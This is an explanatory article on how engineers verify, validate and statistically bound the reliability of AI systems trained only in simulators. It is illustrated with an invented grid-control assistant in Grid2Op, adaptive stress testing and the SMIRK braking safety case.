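# Reliability of AI systems developed only in simulation: verification, validation and the gap to real operation

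## What reliability, verification and validation mean for a system that exists only in simulation

A simulation-only system is an AI system that has been trained and tested entirely in a simulator and has not yet acted in real operation. A simulator is a computer program that imitates the part of the world where the system will later work. Developers of driving software, robot controllers and assistants for power-grid control rooms often begin with such systems. Liu and David (2025), in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, describe simulated environments as controlled, safe and cheap compared with real ones. A power-grid operator, for example, will not let a half-trained program experiment with switching high-voltage lines.

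Engineers judge whether a system that exists only in simulation is fit for use in the same terms as any other machine, chiefly reliability, verification and validation. These terms need more care here because people built the simulator too, and it may be wrong.

### Reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required, for a stated period or number of tasks, under stated conditions. This definition is close to the entry *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, where R(t₁, t₂) denotes the probability of performing as required from time t₁ to time t₂. A companion entry allows the interval to be measured in operating cycles or distance run as well as clock time, provided that the units are clear. For a system that gives advice, the natural unit is the individual case.

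Under this definition, reliability can be calculated only after someone has stated the task, what counts as failure, the period and the mix of situations. In an invented example, an AI assistant recommends actions to grid operators when a power line carries more current than it safely can. "The assistant is 99.9% reliable" means nothing until those terms are stated. Its task might be to relieve an existing overload or to warn of one an hour ahead. Failure also needs a definition, as it does for protection relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment. Electropedia's *reliability of protection* (1995) requires a relay to operate when required and not to operate when not required. The assistant could likewise fail by leaving a line overloaded or by recommending unnecessary switching. A tester who counts only the first kind of failure will report a higher reliability than one who counts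 both, for the same assistant over the same period.

The mix of situations is the easiest of the four to forget. Its technical name is the operational profile: the probability distribution of the situations a system will meet in use. Suppose that the assistant never fails when one line is out of service, and fails in one case out of ten when two lines are out. Where two-line outages make up 1% of cases, its probability of failure per case is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and its reliability for a single case is 99.9%. Move the same assistant to a stormy region where they make up 20% of cases, and its reliability drops to 98%. In general, if situation *i* has probability $p_i$ and the system fails in it with probability $f_i$, then for one case

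$$R = 1 - \sum_i p_i f_i$$

The failure probabilities $f_i$ depend on the assistant, and the weights $p_i$ depend on where it works. Reliability also depends on the length of the period. If cases are independent, the chance of handling 100 of them without a failure is about 90% under the first profile and about 13% under the second.

A system's operating conditions are the stated limits within which its developers intend it to work (in driving, the operational design domain). They might rule out cases with more than two lines down, but unlike a profile, they don't specify how often each permitted case occurs. Two grids can therefore satisfy the same limits and still produce the two very different figures above.

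*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes reliability from accuracy, robustness and safety, three terms often used in its place. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values. An assistant could predict the flow on every line to within 1% on average and still fail often, if its errors fall on the lines that are already near their limits. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, including uses that nobody anticipated. Reliability refers only to the stated conditions, so a highly reliable system can still fail badly just outside them. Safety means not endangering life, health, property or the environment.

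People confuse reliability and safety more than any other pair of terms, but a system can have either one without the other. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999, is a likely example of reliable software in an unsafe system. Engineers knew that its touchdown sensors gave a false momentary signal when the landing legs deployed, but the software requirements did not mention this, according to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017). The most likely explanation for the loss is that the software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines in mid-air. If so, the software caused the crash while meeting its requirements.

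Conversely, an unreliable system can do little harm. If the grid assistant worked only on tomorrow's forecast and a third of its recommendations failed, it would be unreliable. But if an engineer recalculated the flows for each recommendation and rejected the bad ones before anyone acted on them, the failures would only take up some of the engineer's time. Reliability measures how often a system fails, regardless of how much harm the failures cause. Consequence analysis is the part of risk analysis that assesses what harm a failure would cause, to whom, and how severe it would be.

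Grid operators use "reliability" in another sense, to describe the grid itself. Electropedia's entry *reliability (of an electric power system)* (2009) concerns the supply of electricity with few interruptions. A grid can be highly reliable in this sense even if the assistant in its control room is poor, as long as the operators catch the assistant's mistakes.

### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that a system, or a simulator, is adequate for its intended use. *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) describes validation as checking whether "the right product was built". A system can pass verification but fail validation if its written requirements don't match what people needed. Slides hosted by USENIX on the Boeing 787's lithium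 battery fires describe software that met all its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. The software shut down various electronics, including ventilation, and there was no way to redirect smoke out of the cabin.

Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" in a narrower sense, to mean testing how well a trained model generalises to data it did not learn from. Myllyaho and colleagues set that sense aside and argue that it makes little sense to discuss the validation of an AI system without at least a nearly realistic system in a nearly realistic context. Yet simulation is one of the four families of validation method they found in 90 papers, along with real trials, model-centred tests and expert opinion. Where simulation is the only method used, the "nearly realistic context" is itself software, so both the AI system and the simulator need verification and validation.

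| | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Does the assistant meet its written requirements, for instance that every action it recommends obeys the switching rules? | Is the assistant adequate for helping operators to relieve real overloads? |
| The simulator | Does the program compute what its specification prescribes, for instance by solving its power-flow equations correctly? | Does the simulated grid resemble the real one closely enough to train and judge this assistant? |

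A good answer in one cell does not imply a good answer in the others. A simulator can solve its equations perfectly even when they are the wrong equations. It can also be adequate for one use and useless for another. For example, a model that recalculates the state of the power grid every five minutes may be adequate for studying slow overloads, but it cannot represent disturbances that are over within a second. If developers validate an assistant solely by running it in a simulator, their validation of the assistant (top right cell) depends on the validity of the simulator (bottom right cell), whether or not anyone has checked the simulator.

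### How a simulator works

A simulator contains a description of a situation and rules for computing the next one. A clear example is Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that the French transmission operator RTE developed for research on grid control.

1. The simulator holds a state, the full description of the grid at one moment: what each generator produces, what each consumer draws, which lines are in service and how much current each one carries.
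2. It passes an observation to the agent, the program that makes the decisions. The observation covers the present and sometimes a forecast. It never contains the actual future.
3. The agent returns an action, such as reconnecting the lines inside a substation so that current takes another route.
4. A model of change computes the next state, usually five simulated minutes later. Prepared time series supply the new production and demand, and a solver applies the laws of electrical circuits to find the flow on every line. Grid2Op can also imitate automatic protection, disconnecting any line whose overload lasts too long or grows too large.
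5. The simulator records the outcome. It ends the run if a consumer or generator has lost its connection, if the grid has split into separate islands or if the equations have no solution. Otherwise the new state becomes the starting point of the next pass.

Each step covers five minutes, so a simulated day takes 288 steps. Liu and David call the resulting sequence of states a simulation trace.

Grid2Op can be used with different grid models. According to its documentation, the framework has no built-in assumptions about the physics and lets the user choose the solver. Developers can train an agent with a fast, less precise solver and switch to a more accurate one later. The load and generation data also come from outside the framework, often from chronix2grid, a companion program that generates them. A description of how an assistant performed "in Grid2Op" is therefore incomplete unless it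 names the solver, the grid and the time series.

### How an agent learns in one

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions. After each action the simulator returns a reward, a number that the developers have defined to be high when things go well. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures*, set out the formal version. A policy π gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows. Over a run of H steps, training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

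$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

(Here R stands for reward, not reliability.) At first the agent's actions are close to random and most runs end badly. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher reward more probable, and repeats this over a very large number of runs.

One Grid2Op task shows what a reward looks like in practice. The agent can raise an alert for a line to warn that it could not keep the grid running for a set time if that line were disconnected. When the simulator then disconnects the line, the agent receives +1 if the grid survives and there was no alert, −1 if it survives after a needless alert, +2 if it collapses after an alert and −10 if it collapses without one. The competitions that use the task penalise the collapse itself separately. These four values are design choices, and different ones would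 have produced a more or a less cautious agent.

The formula has two consequences for reliability. First, J is an average, so a policy can score well by handling common situations smoothly while failing in rare ones, and a high reward is no substitute for counting failures. Second, the function P is whatever the simulator computes during training, so if a simulator error makes an action look effective, training will reinforce that action as it would a sound one. Liu and David state that traces can serve as training data on the assumption that the simulation is a faithful and valid representation of the system it models.

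### The grid assistant

The developers of the invented assistant trained it by reinforcement learning in Grid2Op. In each simulated case, at least one line exceeds its thermal limit, the current above which it overheats, and the assistant recommends a remedial action. It can recommend changing the connections in a substation, shifting production from one power station to another (redispatching) or cutting wind or solar output (curtailment). The simulator applies the recommendation and recalculates the flows. A recommendation is a failure if it leaves any line overloaded. The assistant has had no failures in 10,000 simulated cases.

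That defines the task, what counts as a failure, and the unit of counting. The operational profile is the mix of cases that the developers' time series and simulated outages produced, which may not match the mix on any real grid. The definition of failure is also narrow, since a recommendation that clears the overload counts as a success even if it is ruinously expensive.

The assistant and its record are made up, but they illustrate a real way of working. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project, includes an assistant for grid congestion among its use cases, and Mussi and colleagues describe it in similar terms, including the kinds of action it recommends. The task attracts interest because it is difficult. One realistic Grid2Op configuration has 118 substations and 186 power lines, and such environments have more than 65,000 discrete actions. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that researchers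 designed with power system operators, also builds on RTE's simulation framework.

The same project also covers rail and air traffic networks. For railways it uses Flatland, which represents a rail network as a two-dimensional grid. Each train is an agent that takes one action per time step, and the simulator introduces breakdowns that stop trains where they are. For air traffic it uses BlueSky, an open-source simulator developed mainly at TU Delft, with models of aircraft performance and a worldwide navigation database. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's summary of the project's work up to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for evaluating the resulting systems.

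Even so, the simulators are not certified instruments. Grid2Op's developers call it a research testbed and state that it "has not been tested in 'production' context". AI4REALNET treats the move out of simulation as a separate use case, in which data are noisy or incomplete and the human operator may have to supply what the assistant lacks.

### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who hears of 10,000 cases without a failure will probably conclude that the assistant is reliable. That conclusion could mean any of three things, and the 10,000 cases support some of them better than others.

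The claim that the assistant is reliable in this simulator applies to one solver, one simulated grid and one mix of cases. The 10,000 cases are direct evidence for that claim, and statistical analysis can show how low a failure rate they support. Whether Grid2Op, as the developers configured it, is adequate for this use is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing the simulator with a real grid. Another 10,000 successes would add almost no evidence that the simulator is adequate, because the simulator itself would have computed them.

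A grid operator cares about the third claim, "reliable in operation". It follows from the first claim only if the second also holds and real overloads occur in roughly the same proportions as the simulated cases. Either condition can fail without affecting the assistant's test results. If the simulated lines shed their load a little more readily than real ones do, the assistant will have learned to recommend actions that are slightly too weak, and it will still have passed all 10,000 cases.

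## Verifying the system against its requirements inside the simulator

Developers can test whether the grid assistant is reliable in its simulator without access to a real grid. To do so, they need requirements written in a form that a computer can check against the record of a simulated run.

### From a requirement to a check

A requirement becomes checkable once someone rewrites it as a condition on the sequence of states that a run produces. Engineers usually write the condition in temporal logic, a notation that adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", because English sentences about time are often ambiguous. The operator □ means "always", and a subscript gives the time window. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet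 horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment:

$$\Box_{[0,\infty]}\,\neg\,(d_h < 500 \,\land\, d_v < 100)$$

For the grid assistant, let L(t) be the load on the most heavily loaded line, as a fraction of its thermal limit, t steps after a recommendation. Let C(t) be the wind and solar output, in megawatts, that the assistant has cut. Two requirements could then be:

$$\psi_1:\; L(1) \le 1 \qquad\qquad \psi_2:\; \Box_{[1,12]}\,\big(C(t) \le 50\big)$$

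The requirement ψ₁ is that no line may exceed its limit at the next five-minute step, which restates the developers' existing definition of failure. The requirement ψ₂ is that curtailment must stay at or below 50 MW throughout the following hour. Without ψ₂, the assistant could often pass by shutting down every wind farm in the region.

Each check gives a pass or a fail, and a margin that measures how close the run came to the boundary between them. Temporal logicians call this margin "robustness", which is not the robustness in NIST's list. The margin for ψ₁ is 1 − L(1). If the worst line ends at 97% of its limit, the run passes with a margin of 0.03, and at 102% it fails with a margin of −0.02. The margin for ψ₂ is 50 minus the highest value C reaches during the hour.

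Engineers judge both requirements together by taking the smaller margin, but this works only if the units are comparable. Suppose the worst line ends at 90% and curtailment peaks at 49 MW, against a cap of 50 MW. The margins are 0.10 and 1 MW, so the line has the smaller number even though curtailment is closer to its limit. Dividing the curtailment margin by the cap gives 0.02, which puts the two in the right order. Corso and colleagues list such differences of scale among the known difficulties with the measure.

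A set of checks can also miss a whole kind of failure. Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Paracosm*, tested a neural network that had to follow another car in 100 simulated runs. A run passed only if the car hit nothing and also moved at least five metres in 15 seconds. In the 49 runs with dense fog they list no collisions, but in 15 of those runs the car hardly moved. With the collision check alone, dense fog would have looked like the car's best weather. (Their breakdown by fog accounts for 12 collisions and the other breakdowns for 14, so the zero may be slightly off.)

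### Scenario testing

In scenario testing, engineers draw up a list of cases, run each one and apply the checks. To build the list, they name the factors that can differ between cases, such as which lines are out, the season and the wind. They divide each factor into classes and choose combinations to run. Running every combination soon becomes impractical. A grid with 186 lines, the size of the Grid2Op configuration described earlier, has 17,205 pairs of lines that could be out together, even with the weather held fixed. If the assistant's grid were that size, its 10,000 cases could not have included every pair.

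Testers therefore need to measure coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible cases their tests have sampled. For factors with a few separate values, a common measure is *k*-wise coverage, which requires every combination of values of any *k* factors to appear in at least one test. Ten factors with two values each have 1,024 full combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair of values from any two factors. Testers who run only those six are assuming that failures need no more than two factors to coincide, and they can miss a failure that needs three.

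Continuous quantities such as wind speed have infinitely many values, so testers can't try them all and instead measure the gaps between tests. Dispersion is the size of the largest region of the parameter space that contains no test. Majumdar and colleagues measured it in a simulation where a pedestrian steps out in front of a car, and they varied the pedestrian's walking speed and the car's distance. The largest empty rectangle took up 9.2% of the space with 100 random tests and 4.1% with 100 tests from a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly.

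With the same driving software throughout, the car failed 7% of the random tests and 10% of the evenly spread ones. When the testers used some of the evenly spread runs to search for faster collisions, it failed 20%. The share of failed tests depends on how the testers choose them, so it is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

If the assistant fails a scenario, its developers know that it violates a requirement in this simulator and can replay the run to find out why, but if it passes every scenario, they know only that the listed cases pass. To conclude anything about the cases in between, they must assume smoothness, meaning that a case between two passes will also pass. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, makes a similar point about the gaps between training examples and adds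 that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty with smoothness. The assumption is especially doubtful for a program that switches substations, because a tiny change in load can make it choose a completely different action. The scenarios also cover only the factors that somebody thought to list.

### Failure search

Engineers can also use an optimiser to look for failures directly. The basic version, falsification, works as follows:

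1. The engineers decide which disturbances the optimiser controls, for example which lines trip, when they trip and how far the wind departs from the forecast.
2. The optimiser proposes a sequence of disturbances. The simulator runs it with the assistant in control and returns the margin.
3. The optimiser alters the sequence and mostly keeps the changes that shrink the margin. It sometimes has to accept a change for the worse, or it can get stuck at a sequence that no small change improves, even though a failure exists elsewhere.
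4. The search stops when the margin falls below zero or the computing budget runs out.

This procedure tends to find failures that nobody cares about. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that in many domains some failure is almost always reachable, since an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment. In the same way, enough simultaneous outages will defeat any grid assistant. Their method therefore looks for the most probable route to a failure. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step *t* and $s_t$ the state, the search looks for

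$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that } s_T \text{ is a failure}$$

Lee and colleagues solve this by using reinforcement learning to train a second agent, an adversary whose actions are the disturbances. At each step, the adversary's reward is log p(xₜ | sₜ), which penalizes less likely disturbances more heavily. It also receives a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure, or a penalty proportional to how far the system was from failing if it doesn't. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is also the most probable.

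Suppose a given line has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tripping in a given step, and the wind has a 1 in 20 chance of falling well short of the forecast. In one failing run, three lines trip, with probability 10⁻⁹ and a sum of logarithms of −20.7. In another, one line trips and the wind falls short, with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a sum of −9.9. The search should return the second run, which is 50,000 times as likely. However, the bonus is fixed, so the adversary receives the same bonus for a slight overload as for a blackout.

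Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They had the software only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. The simulator was also complicated, and *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes its models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. The adversary therefore chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determined the disturbances. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so anyone with the simulator can replay a failure from its list of seeds. The team also ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side to find encounters that ended in a near collision only with the new system. Developers of the grid assistant could compare it with an older controller in the same way.

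Any failure the search finds is a definite failure in the simulator, but its estimated probability is only as accurate as the probabilities the engineers assigned to the disturbances. Someone also has to check that the run makes physical sense, because an optimiser will exploit a bug in the simulator as readily as a weakness in the assistant. If the search finds nothing, the developers know only that this optimiser could not find a failure with this budget. That is often better evidence than the same number of passes in random tests, because the search targets failures, but it does not prove that none exist. Estimating a failure rate requires further techniques such as importance sampling.

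### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover infinitely many runs at once, but it needs a mathematical model that engineers can reason about. Consider a very small model of one power line that has just been overloaded. At each step, the line's temperature T moves halfway towards E, the temperature at which it would settle if the current stayed constant:

$$T_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}T_t + \tfrac{1}{2}E_t$$

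Assume that the line is no hotter than 85 °C when the assistant's action takes effect, that E is at most 80 °C whenever the current is within the thermal limit, and that the line sags dangerously above 90 °C.

Reachability analysis computes the set of all states the model could be in after each step. Here the highest possible temperature falls from 85 °C to 82.5 °C, then to 81.25 °C, and keeps falling towards 80 °C, so it never reaches 90 °C. In larger models the exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so engineers compute a simpler, larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact set.

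A barrier certificate gives the same guarantee without following the steps one by one. Engineers look for a function B of the state that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every dangerous one, then show that no step can take the model from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. In this example, B(T) = T − 85 works. If T is at most 85 and E is at most 80, their average is at most 82.5. This calculation covers every permitted sequence of currents, however long.

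The proof assumes that the assistant has brought the current back within its limit and keeps it there. To prove that too, engineers would have to include the assistant's neural network in the model. Corso and colleagues note that this is possible for small networks, by analysing their weights. According to the National Academies, existing methods do not scale to large deep networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. One alternative is to prove properties of a much simpler program that checks the network's recommendations before they take effect.

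A successful proof shows that, under the stated assumptions, no run of the model can violate the requirement, including runs that nobody thought to test. When a proof attempt fails, some methods return a counterexample, which is a definite failure in the model. Others only fail to find a proof, which leaves the question open, as Lee and colleagues explain for automated theorem proving. In reachability analysis, for instance, the simplified set of reachable states may overlap the danger zone even though the exact set does not.

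Proofs also tend to need cruder models than simulators do. Lee and colleagues report that engineers often simplify the model or analyse only part of the system. The line model above ignores the rest of the grid, while Grid2Op recalculates the flow on every line.

### SMIRK, a braking system that exists only in simulation

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system built for the commercial driving simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a full safety case for SMIRK's machine-learning component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. They stress that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

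When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second component, the safety cage, rejects detections that differ too much from the training data. If the safety cage accepts the detection, SMIRK brakes at full power.

The top-level requirement is that SMIRK starts braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "only if" matters because braking for no reason can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The team broke this requirement down into numerical targets for the detector and checked them on 208,884 simulated images:

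| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of images within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, as a share of images within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

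All of the data came from the simulator. The team used eight human figures from its catalogue, each in 616 scenarios with different walking speeds, directions and positions, for a total of 4,928. In another 100 scenarios, a plain shape such as a cone or a cube crossed the road. The team trained the network on three of the human figures. Engineers who had not helped train it then ran the final test on three others, including the only child figure.

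The network alone produced too many false detections, about half of them pyramids. The safety cage rejected all the shapes, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. However, the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, whereas the last row of the table uses a limit of 3%. With the safety cage, the figure is 2.3%. Read strictly, the network alone fails the requirement on false detections, and the version with the safety cage fails the one on misses per sequence.

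The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then repeated them with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings. The 25 pedestrian scenarios represent 2,430 possible combinations. The team describes them as covering every pair of values, but that would take at least 30 scenarios, because six types of pedestrian and five walking directions make 30 pairs and each scenario covers only one of those.

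SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios, and it never braked for a shape. Two of the 25 runs ended in a collision but still count as passes, because the requirement is only to start braking. In one, the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.11 m/s before impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran straight towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s. In no other scenario did the pedestrian head straight for the car. Hard braking should have slowed the car by several metres per second in the second or so before impact. A tester who looked only at the list of passes would not see that this result needs an explanation.

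The safety case applies only within narrow operating conditions:

- a single-lane rural asphalt road with clear markings, open green fields and no other traffic;
- a car travelling at no more than 70 km/h;
- at most one pedestrian, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h;
- clear daytime weather, with the sun overhead and clean sensors.

Even within these limits, the simulated world is sparse. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a scene contains only what their scripts put there, so the network saw very few things other than pedestrians. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021), which applied a European ethics checklist to SMIRK, classes this version as a minimum viable product.

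### What a proof about a model can exclude

In the line-temperature example, the proof shows only that the line stays below 90 °C if the assumptions hold. On a hot day without wind, a real line might settle at 95 °C even with the current inside its limit and no mistake in the proof. Someone might therefore object that a proof about a model proves nothing about the world. This objection applies most obviously to formal proof, but also to all the other evidence above.

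A proof alone cannot guarantee how a real power line will behave, but it can show that a design is free of a whole class of errors in the system's own logic, which would also occur in the real world. Suppose a grid assistant clears an overload by opening a connection, detects at the next step that the line is no longer overloaded, and recommends closing the connection again. The overload returns, and the cycle repeats. This flaw comes from the assistant's decision rule and would also appear on a real grid, because there too closing the connection restores the old flow if nothing else has changed. Developers who fix the flaw in simulation have therefore also fixed it for the control room. The same is true of a confusion of megawatts with kilowatts, or of two requirements that no action can satisfy together.

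Verification in a simulator can expose an error only if the model includes whatever triggers it. A simulation that included a false touchdown signal could have exposed the probable flaw in the Mars Polar Lander's software. A proof based on a model without that signal would have succeeded despite the flaw.

The objection applies more strongly to the parts of a system that learn from data. SMIRK calculates the time to a collision with ordinary code, and a mistake in that code would matter on real roads as well as simulated ones. But its detector was trained on computer-generated pedestrians, so its 94.4% result may not hold for images from a real camera.

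Engineers can also use a proof to decide what to measure in the real world. In the line example, they would need to check, with a thermometer and weather records, whether the real line's temperature settles at or below 80 °C when the current is within its limit. If they can also bound how far the real line departs from the model, some methods extend the proof to every line within that bound.

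## Estimating a failure rate from simulated runs

The developers can use the grid assistant's 10,000 simulated cases without a failure to calculate an upper limit on its failure probability, the highest value still reasonably compatible with that record. The record does not show that the probability is zero, because an assistant that fails once in 50,000 cases would also complete 10,000 cases without a failure about four times out of five.

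### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that the assistant fails with the same probability *p* in every case and that the cases are independent. The chance of *n* cases without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* were 0.001, the chance of 10,000 clean cases would be about 1 in 22,000, so the record practically rules that value out. If *p* were 0.0001, the chance would be 37%, and a clean record would surprise nobody. By convention, statisticians often draw the line at 5% and solve for *p*:

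$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the limit 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 10,000 cases the limit is 0.0003, or about one failure in 3,300 cases. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developers would need about 3 million cases without a failure. If one of the 10,000 cases had failed, the limit would have been about 4.7/n, or 0.00047.

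Statisticians call 0.0003 a 95% upper limit because, if the true failure probability were higher, fewer than 5% of test campaigns of this size would produce no failures. This does not mean that the true probability has a 95% chance of lying below 0.0003.

In a control room that deals with ten overloads a day, a failure probability of 0.0003 per overload would mean about one failure a year. Whether that is good enough depends on what a failure would cause.

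### The classic arguments on the limits of testing

The same arithmetic led several researchers to conclude that testing alone can't establish very high reliability. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement like those for aircraft, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

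Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. For an observer who starts in complete ignorance and then sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

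$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. To have an even chance of running 10⁹ hours without a failure, the observer must first see 10⁹ failure-free hours. After t₀ failure-free hours, the observer's Bayesian 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/t₀, which in this case is the same as the frequentist limit.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 observed deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate,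 that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the zero-failure formula requires only about 4 million miles without one.

All of these calculations assume that the tester knows nothing about the system except its test results. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a contributor to a system safety mailing list objected that nobody develops a car without taking many precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. The contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and Littlewood and Strigini show why. Someone who needs a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours but can test for only 10³ must more or less believe that the system meets the requirement before the test starts. A good record with the same development method isn't enough to justify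 that belief. After ten successes in ten projects, an observer who started with no information about the method should still expect the next project to fail with probability 1/12, or about 8%.

These arguments concern extreme targets and don't rule out modest ones. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

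Simulation can produce cases much faster than real operation. At ten overloads a day, a real control room would need more than 800 years to collect 3 million cases. If a simulated case takes one second, 100 processors can run them all in under nine hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. They set this exception aside because an aircraft controller has to process ten or more inputs per second, systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to compute each answer, and someone has to judge whether each answer is right.

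Their objections apply less to the grid assistant, since overloads are infrequent and a program checks each outcome. But some targets require too many runs to be practical, even in simulation. If an assistant made a decision every five minutes and had to meet the aircraft requirement, its developers would need 3.6 × 10¹¹ decisions without a failure. Simulating them at one second each would take about 11,000 years on one processor, or a little over a year on 10,000.

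### What the bound takes for granted

The limit of 0.0003 holds only if the cases are independent, the assistant stays the same, the program that counts failures is correct and the cases follow the operational profile. Testers can easily run millions of cases in a simulator, but they can also easily break these conditions without noticing.

Cases are not independent when their outcomes share a common cause. Suppose the developers took 100 cases from each of 100 simulated days. Cases from one day have much the same weather and demand, so an assistant that handles the first will probably handle the others. At the extreme, all the cases from a day succeed or fail together, and the developers have only 100 independent observations. The limit is then about 0.03, a hundred times higher. They could avoid this by generating a new day for each case, but repeating a run with the same random seed would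 add no information.

The assistant must also stay unchanged from the first case to the last. If developers repair it after a failure, the result is a different system with no record of its own. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is to run the new version for a long time without failures. This is a serious worry for a neural network, because retraining it on one failure can change its recommendations in cases it used to handle correctly.

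Statistical models called reliability growth models use the whole history of failures and repairs to estimate the reliability of the latest version. They usually assume that repairs work, at least on average. Repairs bring diminishing returns because the most frequent faults show up first. In the test data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

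A failure detector that misses failures makes the limit too low. If the detector catches only 60% of failures, 10,000 clean results show that *detected* failures have a probability below 0.0003, and the limit for all failures is 0.0003/0.6 = 0.0005. This correction requires knowing the detection rate. If the detector misses a whole kind of failure, such as ruinously expensive recommendations, the clean results put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

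The operational profile can shift the answer much further. Suppose the assistant handled all 10,000 cases without a failure, but only 100 of them had two lines out of service. Those 100 cases show only that its failure probability with two lines out is below about 0.03. This uncertainty hardly matters in a region where two-line outages make up 1% of cases. In the stormy region, where they make up 20%, it raises the 95% limit to about 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006, twenty times 0.0003.

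The factor of twenty is the ratio between how often two-line outages occur in the stormy region and how often they occurred in the tests. In general, if $p_i$ is the real share of situation *i* and $q_i$ is its share in the tests, the limit grows by at most a factor of the largest $p_i/q_i$. A situation that occurs in reality but never in the tests makes this ratio infinite. The developers can easily correct a wrong profile by running new cases in the right proportions, but they need a source other than the simulator for those proportions.

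### Reusing test cases

Suppose the assistant's first version failed in 12 of the 10,000 cases. The developers adjusted it, ran the same cases again, and repeated this until no failures were left. The zero-failure bound no longer applies, because the developers shaped the assistant to pass these particular cases. Its success in them is weak evidence of how it would perform in others. In the extreme case, a program that stored the right answer to each of the 10,000 cases would pass them all and could still fail in every new one.

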